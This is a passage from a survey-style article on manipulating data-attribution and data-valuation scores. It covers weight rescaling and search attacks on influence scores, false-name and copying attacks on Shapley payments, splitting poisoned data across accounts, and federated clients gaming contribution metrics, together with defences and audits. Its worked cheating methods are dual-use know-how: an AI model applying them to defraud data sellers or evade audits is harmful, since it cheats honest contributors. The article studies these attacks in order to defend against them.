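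The paper's formula for the scores has a minus sign that its pseudocode leaves out, so it is unclear whether first place in these experiments means most helpful or most harmful. The trainer can run the same search in either direction, though the success rates might differ.

A vendor would earn more if the trainer promoted many examples at once, which the trainer can attempt by summing the attack loss over a set of examples. Yadav and colleagues report that this worked best with their largest set, 100 images, and that success fell as $k$, the number of top places, grew. They define success as the share of the favoured images that reach the top $k$, but by that definition a set of 100 could score at most 10% when $k=10$, and a larger $k$ should make success easier. Their results make more sense if success means the share of the top $k$ places that the favoured images occupy, which also determines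 pay under a top-$k$ rule.

The trainer may not know which test images will determine the scores. To test this case, Yadav and colleagues optimised the weights on half of each test set and recalculated the scores on the other half. The favoured images tended to rank lower on the second half, so the attack transferred better when $k$ was large. A market could weaken the attack by keeping its test set secret until the trainer has handed over the model, especially if it pays for only a few top-ranked images.

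### Rescaling the weights

In Yadav and colleagues' second attack, the trainer multiplies all the weights by the same positive number. This attack doesn't target any particular example and needs no search. A two-class linear model predicts a class from the sign of a weighted sum, which rescaling doesn't change, so every predicted class stays the same. The model's probabilities do change, and the influence scores change with them.

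Suppose a logistic model has one feature, with a weight of 0.5, and classifies a photograph as a dog when the feature is positive. Two training photographs, both labelled "dog", have feature values of 1 and 3. The length of each photograph's gradient is its feature value times the probability the model assigns to the wrong label.

| Weight | Probability of "dog", first photograph | Probability of "dog", second photograph | Gradient length, first | Gradient length, second |
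|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

With one weight, the Hessian is a single positive number that scales every score equally, so the gradients determine the ranking. For a test photograph of a dog, the second photograph ranks higher than the first under the original model. Doubling the weight makes the model so confident about the second photograph that the first then ranks higher.

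Yadav and colleagues used rescaling to sabotage an existing method for making classifiers fairer. The method trains a base model, uses its influence scores to decide how much weight to give each training example, and then trains a new model on the reweighted data. They tested it on predictions of income, rearrest and credit risk. They measured unfairness by the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups, such as men and women, in how often the model predicts the positive outcome.

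Across all the scaling factors and datasets, rescaling the base model widened the final model's gap by up to 16% and left its accuracy about the same. The effect did not grow steadily with the scaling factor, but an attacker who can try several factors needs only one that works.

Anyone who has the training data should be able to detect this attack easily, though not by checking accuracy alone. Honest training minimises the loss (plus any penalty on large weights), so multiplying the resulting weights by 0.5 or 2 should increase that total. If the trainer has doubled the weights, halving them will reduce it.

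### Examples that cannot reach the top

Even without any limit on accuracy, the search failed for some images. Yadav and colleagues prove that for logistic regression, some examples can never reach the top $k$, whatever weights the trainer chooses.

The proof builds a dataset in which this happens. In a version with two features, the test set is one photograph with features (1, 0), labelled "dog". The training set contains an identical photograph, an opposite one with features (−1, 0), also labelled "dog", and an unrelated one with features (0, 1). Let $p$ be the probability of "dog" that the model gives the test photograph. If positive scores mean helpful, the influence scores are

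$$\text{identical: }\frac{1-p}{2p},\qquad \text{opposite: }-\frac12,\qquad \text{unrelated: }0.$$

The trainer can change $p$ by changing the weights, but the identical photograph always has a positive score and the opposite one always has a negative score. With $k$ copies of the identical photograph in the training set, the opposite one can never reach the top $k$. Yadav and colleagues' formula has the reverse sign, so the identical photograph can never reach the top instead.

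The theorem shows that such examples exist but not how common they are, so the failures in the experiments could be impossible cases or just unsuccessful searches. The theorem also assumes fixed features. A trainer who controls a whole deep network can change them, so two photographs that are opposites under one set of weights need not be opposites under another.

### Invented scores

A dishonest trainer might instead publish made-up scores. Yadav and colleagues describe a test that could reveal this to an auditor who has the model and can request scores for new test inputs but has no access to the training data.

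The test uses the fact that an honest influence score is the test input's gradient multiplied by a fixed vector for each training example:

$$\text{score}(z,z')=\nabla\ell(\hat w,z')^\top m_z,\qquad m_z=\frac1n H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\hat w,z).$$

Suppose an auditor submits a test input with gradient (1, 0) to a model with two weights and learns that a certain training example scores 0.3. For a second input, with gradient (0, 1), the example scores −0.1. For a third, with gradient (2, 1), it must then score $2\times0.3-0.1=0.5$. Any other answer shows that the trainer did not use the formula. With $d$ weights, the auditor needs $d$ inputs with independent gradients to work out $m_z$, and the proposed test then checks $d$ more. This amounts to checking the rank of the table of scores (the number of independent rows), which cannot exceed $d$ if the trainer used the formula.

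For the Caltech-101 model, this would take more than 400,000 test inputs, but the dataset has 1,736 test images. The test also detects only false scores that break the linear pattern. A trainer who multiplied all of one example's scores by 10 would pass, because this is the same as replacing $m_z$ with $10m_z$. Yadav and colleagues leave the design of such attacks to future work.

An auditor who also had the training data could recalculate the scores and detect any invented scores. But a trainer who had manipulated the weights would still pass this check, because the published scores would be correct for the published model.

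### Exposing a manipulated model

For a linear model, the simplest check is to retrain it. The loss is convex, so with an ordinary penalty on large weights there is only one best set of weights. An auditor with the data can find it with little computation and compare the attribution rankings. Yadav and colleagues suggest a related check of whether the released model is at a minimum of the training loss. This is harder to apply to deep networks because developers often stop training before reaching a minimum, so even an honestly trained model may fail.

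Large models are too expensive to retrain routinely. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that trainers keep a record of the data, code, settings and intermediate copies of the model. An auditor can then rerun short segments of training and check that each one leads to the next saved copy. Another test, which needs less computation, checks whether a segment used the data listed for it. It relies on models' tendency to fit data unusually well just after training on it. The checks can take as little as 1.3% of the computation used for the original training.

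Such a record should expose Yadav and colleagues' attack, because ordinary training would not produce the final adjustment. An auditor who reran only a random sample of segments could miss that adjustment, so it would be sensible to always include the last segment.

The trainer might try to disguise the adjustment by finding batches of real training examples whose gradients push the weights in the desired direction. Choi and colleagues would make this harder by requiring the trainer to fix the order of the data in advance. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) tested existing methods for replacing the batches in a training record with false ones. The false batches left discrepancies often several orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences between computers, so a careful auditor would notice them.

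A trainer who can't share the data or the model could in principle supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a standard image network. At that rate, 1,000 steps would take more than ten days. Their own system takes under a minute to prove the main operations of language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. But it proves only how well a model performs on text that the auditor chooses, so a manipulated model that performed nearly as well as an honestly trained one could pass.

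Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ZK-Value*, avoid the problem by calculating the scores without a trained model, so there are no weights to manipulate. Their system values data by how much it would help a classifier that labels each input by looking at similar training examples. The operator can prove within seconds or minutes that the payments follow from the data the sellers and buyer committed to. However, the scores may not reflect what the data is worth to the model the buyer actually trains.

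*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) describes a way to check the scores themselves. It treats them as predictions of what would happen if the trainer used different subsets of the data. The auditor chooses random subsets and random seeds, asks the trainer to train a model on each, and secretly repeats some of the runs. The auditor then checks whether the scores' average squared error is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest that any scores could achieve. Without this comparison, a trainer who halved every score to save money could claim that the remaining error was unavoidable.

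The number of models the auditor must train does not depend on the size of the dataset, but it grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. The check is therefore better at detecting widespread cheating than a single inflated score. If each subset includes each example with probability one half, raising one optimal score by $\beta$ adds $\beta^2$ to the error. With 50,000 examples and model outputs between −1 and 1, the root-mean-square score is at most about 0.0045. A trainer could raise one score by 0.09, about 20 times that limit, and add only 0.008 to the error. Detecting this would take on the order of 15,000 training runs, ignoring constant factors.

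### From linear models to deep networks

*Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the study, again used only logistic regression. Its search would be harder to run on a deep network, where calculations with the inverse Hessian take more compute and the influence function is less accurate. But the trainer would have more freedom, because many different networks can fit the same data about equally well.

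*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that changing only the random starting weights or the order of the data typically produces a different network with nearly the same accuracy. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect. A trainer could therefore train many networks honestly and release the one that ranks a friend's data highest. If an example has a 1% chance of reaching the top $k$ in each run, and the runs are independent, 100 runs give a 63% chance of this happening at least once. The chosen network would be at least as close to a minimum as any other, and its training record would be genuine. Choi and colleagues' requirement that the trainer commit to a random seed in advance would prevent this kind of selection.

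The trainer might also manipulate scores by choosing when to stop training. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2026) shows in a toy model that one example's influence on another can rise, fall and change sign during training. A payment rule that uses a single saved copy of the model would therefore need to specify which copy.

The most direct evidence on neural networks is Keating and colleagues' attack on payments to authors, tested on a language model with about 11 million weights. The attack exploits the low-loss penalty by fine-tuning the model on the authors' books, which shrinks those books' gradients, and partly unlearning the free books, which enlarges theirs. The table shows the authors' share of payments under TRAK and under LoGra, an influence method designed for large language models.

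| Change to the model | Accuracy on the authors' text | Authors' share under TRAK | Authors' share under LoGra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 72% | 72% |
| Fine-tuning only | 60.5% | 65% | 67% |
| Fine-tuning and weak unlearning | 58.0% | 47% | 61% |
| Fine-tuning and strong unlearning | 48.4% | 26% | 60% |

Under LoGra, weak unlearning achieved nearly the full effect with about half the loss of accuracy. Keating and colleagues argue that the model kept its value, citing as evidence that another language model matched its output to the right book at least 79% of the time after every version of the attack, up from 67%. This test measures whether the text sounds like the book, which is a weaker test than predicting the authors' text correctly.

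The attack also shows a limit of training records. An auditor who reran every step would find the record accurate, because the company doesn't need to hide any steps. To prevent the attack, a payment agreement would have to specify which training steps the company may take before anyone calculates the scores.

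## Copying data and splitting identities to raise a valuation

A seller can collect more money by registering under several names and copying or dividing data among them. This works even when the developer trains honestly and calculates every Shapley value exactly, because the Shapley value depends on how many accounts share the credit. The seller submits genuine data, doesn't tamper with the model, and lies only about identity, unlike participants who misreport how much their data helps.

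### Two sellers, three accounts

*A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) gives the basic case. Two sellers hold identical data worth 1 to the buyer, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If one of them registers a copy under a second name, each of the three accounts has a Shapley value of 1/3. The cheat collects 2/3 and the honest seller 1/3, although the buyer has gained nothing. With $k$ false accounts, the cheat collects $(k+1)/(k+2)$.

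*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves that copying never lowers a seller's total Shapley value if data has diminishing returns and a second copy adds nothing. In each order in which datasets could join, only the first of the seller's copies earns credit. With more copies, the first one tends to join earlier, when new data is worth more.

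Suppose a seller's data adds 3 points of accuracy if it joins before two other sellers, 2 if it joins between them and 1 if it joins last. With one account, these cases are equally likely and the average is 2. With two accounts holding the same data, the probabilities become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the seller's total rises to 2.33. As the seller adds copies, this total approaches 3, the data's value on its own. The potential gain is therefore largest when many other sellers hold similar data. If ten sellers hold identical data, one of them could use 90 false accounts to raise its share from 10% to 91%.

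Copying lowers a seller's valuation when their data is useful only in combination with another seller's data. If two sellers' datasets are worth 1 together and nothing apart, each seller is credited with 1/2, but a seller who registers a copy is credited with only 1/3 in total.

Real data seems to have diminishing returns often enough for copying to raise a seller's valuation. Han and colleagues tested copying on records of forest cover and two image collections, and the copying seller's share of the total Shapley value rose in every setting. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) reports the same pattern for handwritten digits, where the honest party's value fell as the other party added copies.

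### Why a different formula is not enough

One possible remedy is to replace the Shapley value with the Banzhaf value, which averages a contributor's effect over all subsets of the other contributors, weighting each subset equally. Agarwal and colleagues instead keep the Shapley value but reduce it when a seller's data resembles other data in the market. In their example, each identical dataset from another account divides the value by $e$, about 2.7. The table applies these rules to the two-seller case.

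| Accounts held by the cheat | Shapley value: cheat, honest seller | Banzhaf value: cheat, honest seller | Similarity penalty: cheat, honest seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.18, 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.50, 0.25 | 0.09, 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.38, 0.13 | 0.04, 0.01 |

Under both alternatives the cheat gains nothing, but much of the money goes unpaid. When the cheat has two accounts, the Banzhaf values add up to only 0.75. If the developer scales them up to pay out the full amount, each account receives 1/3, so the cheat again gets 2/3.

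Agarwal and colleagues prove that if sellers are anonymous, no rule can both pay out the full value and resist copying. In the example, the three accounts have identical data, so a rule that can't tell them apart has to pay them equally, and a full payout gives each of them a third.

The honest seller also loses under both remedies. Under the Banzhaf value, a first copy leaves the cheat's total score unchanged but halves the honest seller's, so a seller could use copying to hurt a competitor without lowering their own score.

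### The shell company attack

A seller can also gain by dividing a dataset among several accounts without copying anything. Lee, Tang and colleagues call this the shell company attack in *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025). It works against valuations that treat each seller's whole dataset as one contributor. Ghorbani and Zou used this kind of valuation for data from groups of patients. The Shapley Royalty Share, a proposed rule for paying copyright holders whose work trained an image generator, also uses it.

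Suppose sellers A and B each hold two batches of similar photographs, and successive batches add 16, 8, 4 and 2 points of accuracy. The four batches add 30 points in total, so each seller receives 15. B then puts its two batches in separate accounts. A adds 24 points if it joins first, 12 if it joins between B's two accounts and 6 if it joins last. A's score is the average of these, so it falls to 14, and B receives 16 across its two accounts.

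A loses because it sometimes joins in the middle, where it adds 12 points, less than the 15 it averages at the two ends. This happens when the gains from extra data fall steeply at first and then level off. Let $g(s)$ be the expected gain in performance from adding one example to $s$ others. Lee and colleagues prove that splitting raises a seller's expected total if all the data comes from the same distribution and

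$$g(s)+g(s+2)>2\,g(s+1).$$

Economists call this condition prudence. It means each gain is smaller than the one before, but by a shrinking amount. If the four batches had added 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, splitting would have changed nothing.

The Faithful Group Shapley Value (FGSV) removes the incentive by calculating a Shapley value for every training example and adding up the values in each account. Moving examples between one owner's accounts then doesn't change the owner's total. If we treat each batch above as one example, each is worth 7.5, and B receives 15 however many accounts it uses.

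Lee and colleagues prove that FGSV is the only group valuation that meets five conditions. Three extend to groups the conditions Ghorbani and Zou used to justify the Shapley value, which concern useless data, interchangeable data and adding performance measures together. The fourth requires the groups' values to add up to the value of the whole dataset. The fifth, faithfulness, is new and requires that a group's value not depend on how the rest of the data is divided.

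Only FGSV satisfies all five conditions. If every example is in its own group, the four conditions other than faithfulness force the ordinary Shapley values. If some examples are then merged into one group, faithfulness keeps the values of all the other examples the same, so the merged group must receive the rest of the total, which is the sum of its members' Shapley values. Other rules, such as giving every example the same value, also make splitting pointless, but that rule gives value to useless data.

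### Calculating the faithful value

Lee and colleagues avoid training a model on every subset of the data by rewriting the value of a group $G$, in a dataset $D$ of $n$ examples, as

$$\text{FGSV}(G)=\frac{|G|}{n}\big[U(D)-U(\varnothing)\big]+\sum_{s=1}^{n-1}T(s).$$

The group starts with a share proportional to its size, and the terms $T(s)$ adjust that share for quality. The group nearly always makes up about the same proportion of a large random subset as it does of the full dataset. For large $s$, the developer can therefore draw subsets with that proportion, add one example from the group or one from outside it, and compare the resulting models. For small $s$, the developer averages over all possible proportions.

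If performance is stable enough when individual examples change, the number of models needed grows roughly in proportion to $n$, the number of examples. Estimating each example's Shapley value separately and adding up the results takes on the order of $n^2$ models for the same accuracy. The faster method no longer needs fewer models if there are almost as many groups as examples. Even with this method, a dataset of 50,000 examples would need about 100,000 models, since the developer must compare at least one pair of models for nearly every subset size.

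In an artificial game with 64 to 256 players and known Shapley values, the method was more accurate overall than seven competitors given the same number of evaluations. Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on 30 logos from each of four brands. When they split the Google and Sprite logos into two accounts each, those brands' royalty shares rose under the Shapley Royalty Share. Both brands even received more than Vodafone for images requested as Vodafone logos. The shares based on FGSV stayed about the same.

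Group valuations can be misleading even when nobody is cheating. Lee and colleagues divided records from 442 diabetes patients in seven ways by sex, age and body mass index. Under the earlier group valuation method, each of the three age groups ranked as the most valuable in at least one division, whereas FGSV always ranked the youngest group first.

FGSV does not stop copying, and in one way makes it easier. In the two-seller case, a cheat could submit the same photograph twice from a single account and collect 2/3. Under the older valuation, a duplicate within one account would have earned nothing extra. Lee and colleagues suggest deleting duplicates before calculating the values, but they regard copying as an open problem. They also point out that the Banzhaf value discourages genuine contributors from duplicating their own data but does not stop people who submit only copies of someone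 else's. If one seller holds all the useful data, a newcomer who copies it raises their Banzhaf value from 0 to 1/2.

### Merging accounts before valuing them

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, try to deal with both copies and splits by grouping data that appears to have a common origin. How hard that is depends on what the cheat does:

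- In a pure split, each false account holds different examples, so nothing in the data need link the accounts.
- If the accounts share exact copies, the developer can find them by comparing files.
- If the copies are paraphrased, translated or otherwise altered, the developer needs a measure of similarity or a record of where the data came from.

Splitting data between accounts without copying it can be profitable even without the levelling-off that Lee and colleagues assume. Suppose A's and B's data are worth 1 together and nothing apart, so each receives 1/2. If A divides its data between two accounts and the model needs both parts, all three accounts are essential and receive 1/3 each, which gives A 2/3 in total. Burnat and Davidson use this example to prove that a market cannot both pay visible accounts their exact Shapley values and make false names unprofitable in every case.

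FGSV avoids this by valuing examples instead of accounts. If A holds two essential examples and B holds one, A receives 2/3 whether it submits its examples from one account or two. But A could still try to split one example into two, for instance by submitting a long document as two short ones.

In Burnat and Davidson's method, the developer links any two pieces of data that seem to share an origin, based on file comparisons, similarity scores, source records or account details. Everything connected by a chain of links forms a cluster. "Quotient" is the mathematical term for treating linked items as one in this way. The developer then removes duplicates within each cluster and calculates a Shapley or Banzhaf value for the whole cluster. Both are semivalues, which are weighted averages of marginal contributions. The developer then divides each cluster's value among the accounts in it.

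The final step can undo the others. In the two-seller case, a similarity test would put all three accounts in one cluster worth 1. If the developer divides this equally among the accounts, the cheat still receives 2/3. Burnat and Davidson prove that cheating earns nothing if it leaves the clusters and their contents unchanged and does not increase the cheat's total share of any cluster. Here, meeting the second condition requires the developer either to know that two of the accounts have the same owner or to use a division rule that extra accounts cannot influence.

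When the conditions hold only roughly, and the developer can match the cheat's clusters before and after the attack, the gain is at most

$$A+L+D+2K\eta.$$

$A$ covers extra shares that the cheat obtains within clusters, and $L$ covers the value of any altered copies that end up in new clusters. $D$ covers changes in the matched clusters' values, and the last term covers estimation error across $K$ clusters. The formula shows what can go wrong, but a developer would need to know how the attack works to calculate most of it.

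The table shows the cheating seller's total payment as a multiple of what that seller would have earned honestly, averaged over 50 runs. The market had eight sellers with 60 artificial examples each.

| Attack | Shapley value, no merging | Banzhaf value, no merging | Merging by source record | Merging by similarity | Merging by true owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure split into three accounts | 1.60 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
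| Exact copies in extra accounts | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Near-copies in extra accounts | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Merging by similarity stopped the copying attacks but had no effect on pure splits. The Banzhaf value resisted all three attacks without any evidence about where the data came from, although these figures don't include any scaling to distribute the full value.

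Burnat and Davidson made the near-copies by adding a little random noise to examples. Even in a test on news articles, they added noise to the lists of numbers that represented the articles rather than paraphrasing the text. The experiments therefore do not show whether the method would recognise an article that a language model had rewritten.

### When the evidence is wrong

A missed link lets a cheat's copy count as separate data, while a false link merges unrelated honest sellers. Burnat and Davidson tested both errors by starting with the true owner of each account, introducing mistakes, and dividing each cluster's value equally among its accounts. False links did far more damage. Without merging, the near-copy attack multiplied the cheat's payment by 1.71.

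| Share of links affected | Cheat's payment with missed links | Cheat's payment with false links |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 1.43 |
| 20% | 1.02 | 1.89 |
| 40% | 1.13 | 2.46 |

When 20% of unrelated pairs of accounts were falsely linked, merging accounts was worse than leaving them separate. A cheat with three accounts in a cluster takes three shares of the cluster's combined value, including value from honest sellers placed there by mistake. Splitting the value in proportion to the number of distinct examples each account supplied reduced the problem, lowering the cheat's payment from 1.80 to 1.38 in a separate set of runs at the 20% rate.

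The right similarity threshold also varies between datasets. On CIFAR-10 images, thresholds of 0.90 and above removed the gain from near-copies. On news articles, thresholds up to 0.90 worked, but at 0.95 the cheat received 1.78 times the honest payment because the noisy copies no longer counted as similar.

Burnat and Davidson propose choosing the threshold in advance by simulating how often it would merge unrelated sellers. They tested this procedure on STL-10, an image collection they had not used to develop it. The procedure gave a recommended threshold of at least 0.78, and the cheat's payment was 1.70 at 0.75 but 1.00 at 0.80. But the attack was not profitable on STL-10 even without merging, so the test shows that the procedure can avoid a harmful threshold without showing that it can stop a profitable attack.

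### What honest sellers lose

A developer who sees only the data cannot tell whether two matching accounts belong to one cheater or to two people who independently gathered the same data. Any rule that discounts copies therefore risks underpaying honest sellers. Two honest sellers with identical data each receive 0.18 instead of 0.50 under the similarity penalty.

Merging can also treat sellers unequally when their data is equally useful. Suppose three hospitals independently collect scans that are equally useful to a model, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Two of them use the same brand of scanner, and a similarity test merges their data. The two resulting clusters are worth 1/2 each, so the hospital with the different scanner receives 1/2 and the others receive 1/4 each.

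A market could instead check who owns each account, which would deal with pure splits as well as copies. But this costs money and requires sellers to give up some privacy. The market could also charge for each account, since each false account earns less than the one before. If the two sellers in the basic case were sharing $60,000, the first false account would bring in $10,000, the second $5,000 and the third $3,000. A fee would have to exceed $10,000 to prevent the attack entirely, and the honest seller would pay it too.

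### Spreading poisons across accounts

Extra accounts can also help an attacker hide poisoned data from a developer who scores each account. Unlike a cheating seller, who wants a high total across all accounts, the attacker wants no single account to stand out.

UTrace scores each data owner by averaging their 32 highest attribution scores, so an owner with 32 poisoned examples scoring 0.8 each gets 0.8. If the attacker splits those examples evenly among four accounts and all other examples score zero, each account's average falls to 0.2. With 32 accounts, it falls to 0.025. UTrace found a smaller proportion of malicious owners when there were four, and one attacker using four accounts could have a similar effect.

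If the developer discovers that the accounts have one owner, combining them can reveal the attack, but it matters whether the developer combines the accounts before scoring them or adds up their scores afterwards. Suppose five accounts each hold enough poisoned data for the attack to work. Their Shapley values for the misbehaviour add up to 1, but their leave-one-out values are all zero because the attack still works when any one account is removed. The developer would have to remove all five accounts together to see any effect.

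Scoring individual examples, as Hammoudeh and Lowd do, avoids the problem because moving a poisoned example to another account doesn't change its score. An attacker can still dilute the scores by adding more poisoned examples. Merging accounts by similarity could let a poisoner frame a competitor by copying the competitor's public data into a poisoned account, so that the developer links the two and blames both. Burnat and Davidson did not test this attack, and their guarantees do not cover poisoning.

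## Manipulating contribution scores in federated learning

In federated learning, the server pays clients for data it never sees, and a dishonest client can falsify both its data and its model update. Contribution scores matter most when a few organisations share the proceeds of a joint model. *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MELLODDY, a drug-discovery project in which competing pharmaceutical companies worked together.

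### How a server scores updates

At the start of each round, the server sends every client the current weights, $w_t$. Each client trains on its own data and sends back the difference between the old weights and its new ones. The server averages these updates, usually giving more weight to clients with more data, and subtracts the average from $w_t$ to get $w_{t+1}$.

Xu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *ACE*, attacked five ways of scoring clients from their updates:

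- FedSV averages the updates from every subset of clients, measures each resulting model's loss on the server's validation data, and calculates Shapley values from the losses.
- Leave-one-out compares the new shared model's loss with the loss it would have had without the client's update.
- CFFL measures the accuracy of the client's own updated model on the validation data.
- RFFL measures the cosine of the angle between the client's update and the average update.
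- GDR uses similar cosines to estimate Shapley values.

The server adds up each client's scores over all rounds and converts the totals into shares. RFFL and GDR need no validation data, but they give high-scoring clients more weight in later averages. A client that scores well early therefore pulls the average towards its updates, and the server then judges it against that average.

These methods can disagree widely even when every client is honest. In one of Pejo and colleagues' tests, a client held 51% of the data. A cosine-based method gave it 56% of the credit, and an approximation of the Shapley value gave it 19%. In another test, one of five clients had completely random labels. The Shapley approximation gave it 18.9% of the credit and gave 20.3% to the client with correct labels, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The cosine method separated them better, at 17.3%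 and 21.5%. *Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation between cosine rankings and Shapley rankings on CIFAR-10. A score may therefore be a poor measure of a client's contribution even before an attack changes it.

### Predicting the average update

Xu and colleagues' attacker has poor data and wants a high score. They reason that most methods will reward an update close to the average, because the average draws on everyone's data, including the best. The client can't see the other updates before sending its own, but it can predict their average from the shared model's past movements:

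$$\hat g_t=g_{t-1}+H\,(w_t-w_{t-1})$$

Here $g_{t-1}$ is the previous round's average update, and $H$ is the curvature of the loss between the last two models. The client estimates the second term with L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that infers curvature from past changes, here those of the last three rounds.

Suppose the model has one weight, which has moved from 2 to 1.6 and then to 1.36, so the two updates were 0.4 and 0.24. The update fell by 0.16 while the weight fell by 0.4, so the curvature is $0.16/0.4=0.4$. The weight has since fallen by another 0.24, so the client predicts an update of $0.24-0.4\times0.24=0.144$. The client has used no data, but its prediction is exactly right if the loss is quadratic with its minimum at 1.

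Predictions for real networks are less accurate, and the errors can accumulate. If the predicted change in the update is larger than the model's last movement, the client discards the prediction and sends the previous average with a little noise added. On a small network, a prediction took 0.004 seconds, while honest training took 1.1 seconds.

The client can adapt ACE to the scoring method. If the server uses validation data, the client predicts two rounds ahead and sends the combined step. If the server uses the cosine between each update and the average, the client can multiply its own update by a large constant, which pulls the average toward it. For example, if two clients send perpendicular updates of equal length, each has a cosine of 0.71 with the average. If one client triples its update, its cosine rises to 0.95 and the other's falls to 0.32. Xu and colleagues prove that, when the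 server takes a fixed weighted average, a large enough multiplier lets the attacker overtake any other client. GDR makes all updates the same length before comparing them, which should prevent this.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for ten clients with 731 to 7,265 images each. The attacker is the client that scored lowest when honest, and it does not multiply its updates.

| Scoring method | Attacker's share when honest | Share with ACE | Rank with ACE | Model accuracy when honest | Accuracy with ACE |
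|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedSV | −2.4% | 13.7% | 2 | 70.8% | 71.5% |
| Leave-one-out | −13.6% | 17.4% | 2 | 70.8% | 71.5% |
| CFFL | 8.6% | 10.6% | 2 | 60.7% | 62.0% |
| RFFL | 4.5% | 19.6% | 1 | 71.0% | 70.9% |

ACE also raised the attacker's score under GDR. The attacker was probably the client with the fewest images. If so, it held 1.8% of the data and received almost a fifth of the credit under RFFL.

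The improvement in rank can overstate the attacker's gain. Under CFFL, all the shares are close to 10% because the clients' models have similar accuracies. The attacker rises from last place to second but would earn only $2,000 more from a $100,000 pool. Under RFFL, it would earn about $15,000 more.

The attack still worked when the client guessed the wrong scoring method. Xu and colleagues also tested five defences on CIFAR-10, using CFFL and RFFL. Multi-Krum, Trimmed-Mean, FABA and Sniper look for updates that differ from the rest, and FoolsGold looks for clients whose updates are suspiciously alike. None of the five caught the attacker in more than two of 60 rounds (3.3%), whereas picking one client at random each round would catch it 10% of the time. Outlier filters would be expected to miss this attacker, because it aims for the middle of the clients' updates.

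The server has the same record of past models as the client, so it could make the same prediction and look for updates that match it too closely. Xu and colleagues did not test this defense. An attacker could respond by adding noise to its updates or doing some genuine training.

### Supplying different data for each coalition

FedSV uses the same update from a client in every subset. Other systems retrain the model for each subset, and clients supply their data again each time. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a client in such a system can profit by changing the data it supplies from one subset to another.

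In their setting, each client's data consists of several blocks, such as apartment listings from different regions. The server first trains the final model on all the blocks. It then has the clients retrain on smaller sets of blocks and uses the results to calculate each block's Shapley value. A client's value is the sum over its blocks. Because the Shapley value is linear, client $i$'s total is a weighted sum of the performance $v(S)$ of every model:

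$$\phi_i=\sum_S \beta_i(S)\,v(S)$$

The weight $\beta_i(S)$ is positive when the client supplies a larger share of the blocks in $S$ than of all the blocks, and negative when it supplies a smaller share. The client therefore improves its data when the weight is positive and degrades it when the weight is negative. The client can't change the final model's performance, which the server already knows.

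Suppose client A has two blocks and client B has one. Any one block adds 12 points of accuracy, any two add 24, and all three add 30.

| Blocks used | Weight in A's value | Honest accuracy gain | Gain when A cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's block | −1/3 | 12 | 12 |
| One of A's blocks (two cases) | +1/6 each | 12 | 24, because A secretly uses both blocks |
| Both of A's blocks | +1/3 | 24 | 24 |
| B's block and one of A's (two cases) | −1/6 each | 24 | 12, because A makes its block useless |
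| All three blocks | +2/3 | 30 | 30 |

When A cheats, its value under the weighted sum rises from 20 to 28, and B's falls from 10 to 2.

Zheng and colleagues tested the attack with three clients, who held 11 or 12 blocks in total. The clients held different records in the apartment-rent test, different features of the same records in the bank-marketing test, and different records and features in the health-survey test. The table shows how much the attacker's value increased.

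| Valuation method | Apartment rents | Bank marketing | Health survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 139% | 106% | 210% |
| Leave-one-out | 53,265% | 5,539% | 9,738% |
| Banzhaf value | 348% | 81% | 262% |
| Beta Shapley (a reweighted Shapley value) | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Truth-Shapley | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The leave-one-out percentages are so large because the honest values were close to zero. In the apartment test, for example, the attacker's value rose by 1.99 from about 0.004. In the bank and health tests, the attacker spoiled data but did not add blocks, because adding blocks with different features would have been difficult.

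### When honesty pays

Zheng and colleagues prove that a linear valuation removes the incentive to cheat if its weights meet two conditions. First, the performance of a set that includes only part of a client's data must not affect that client's value or the other clients' total value. Second, when a set includes all of a client's data but is not the full set, better performance must never lower that client's value or raise the other clients' total. The proof also assumes that each client expects its complete, genuine dataset to produce a better model than anything else it could submit.

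Truth-Shapley, the proposed method, meets these conditions. It treats each client's whole dataset as one unit, calculates each client's Shapley value, and then divides that value among the client's blocks. In the example, A's data is worth 24 alone, B's is worth 12, and together they are worth 30, so A receives 21 and B receives 9. A's total depends on only one retrained model that A can influence, the one trained on A's data alone. Its weight is positive, so spoiling the data would cost A money.

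The assumption fails if A finds better data after the final model has been trained. If A secretly used public data to raise its solo result from 24 to 30, its value would rise from 21 to 24. Zheng and colleagues also exclude clients who want to damage the final model.

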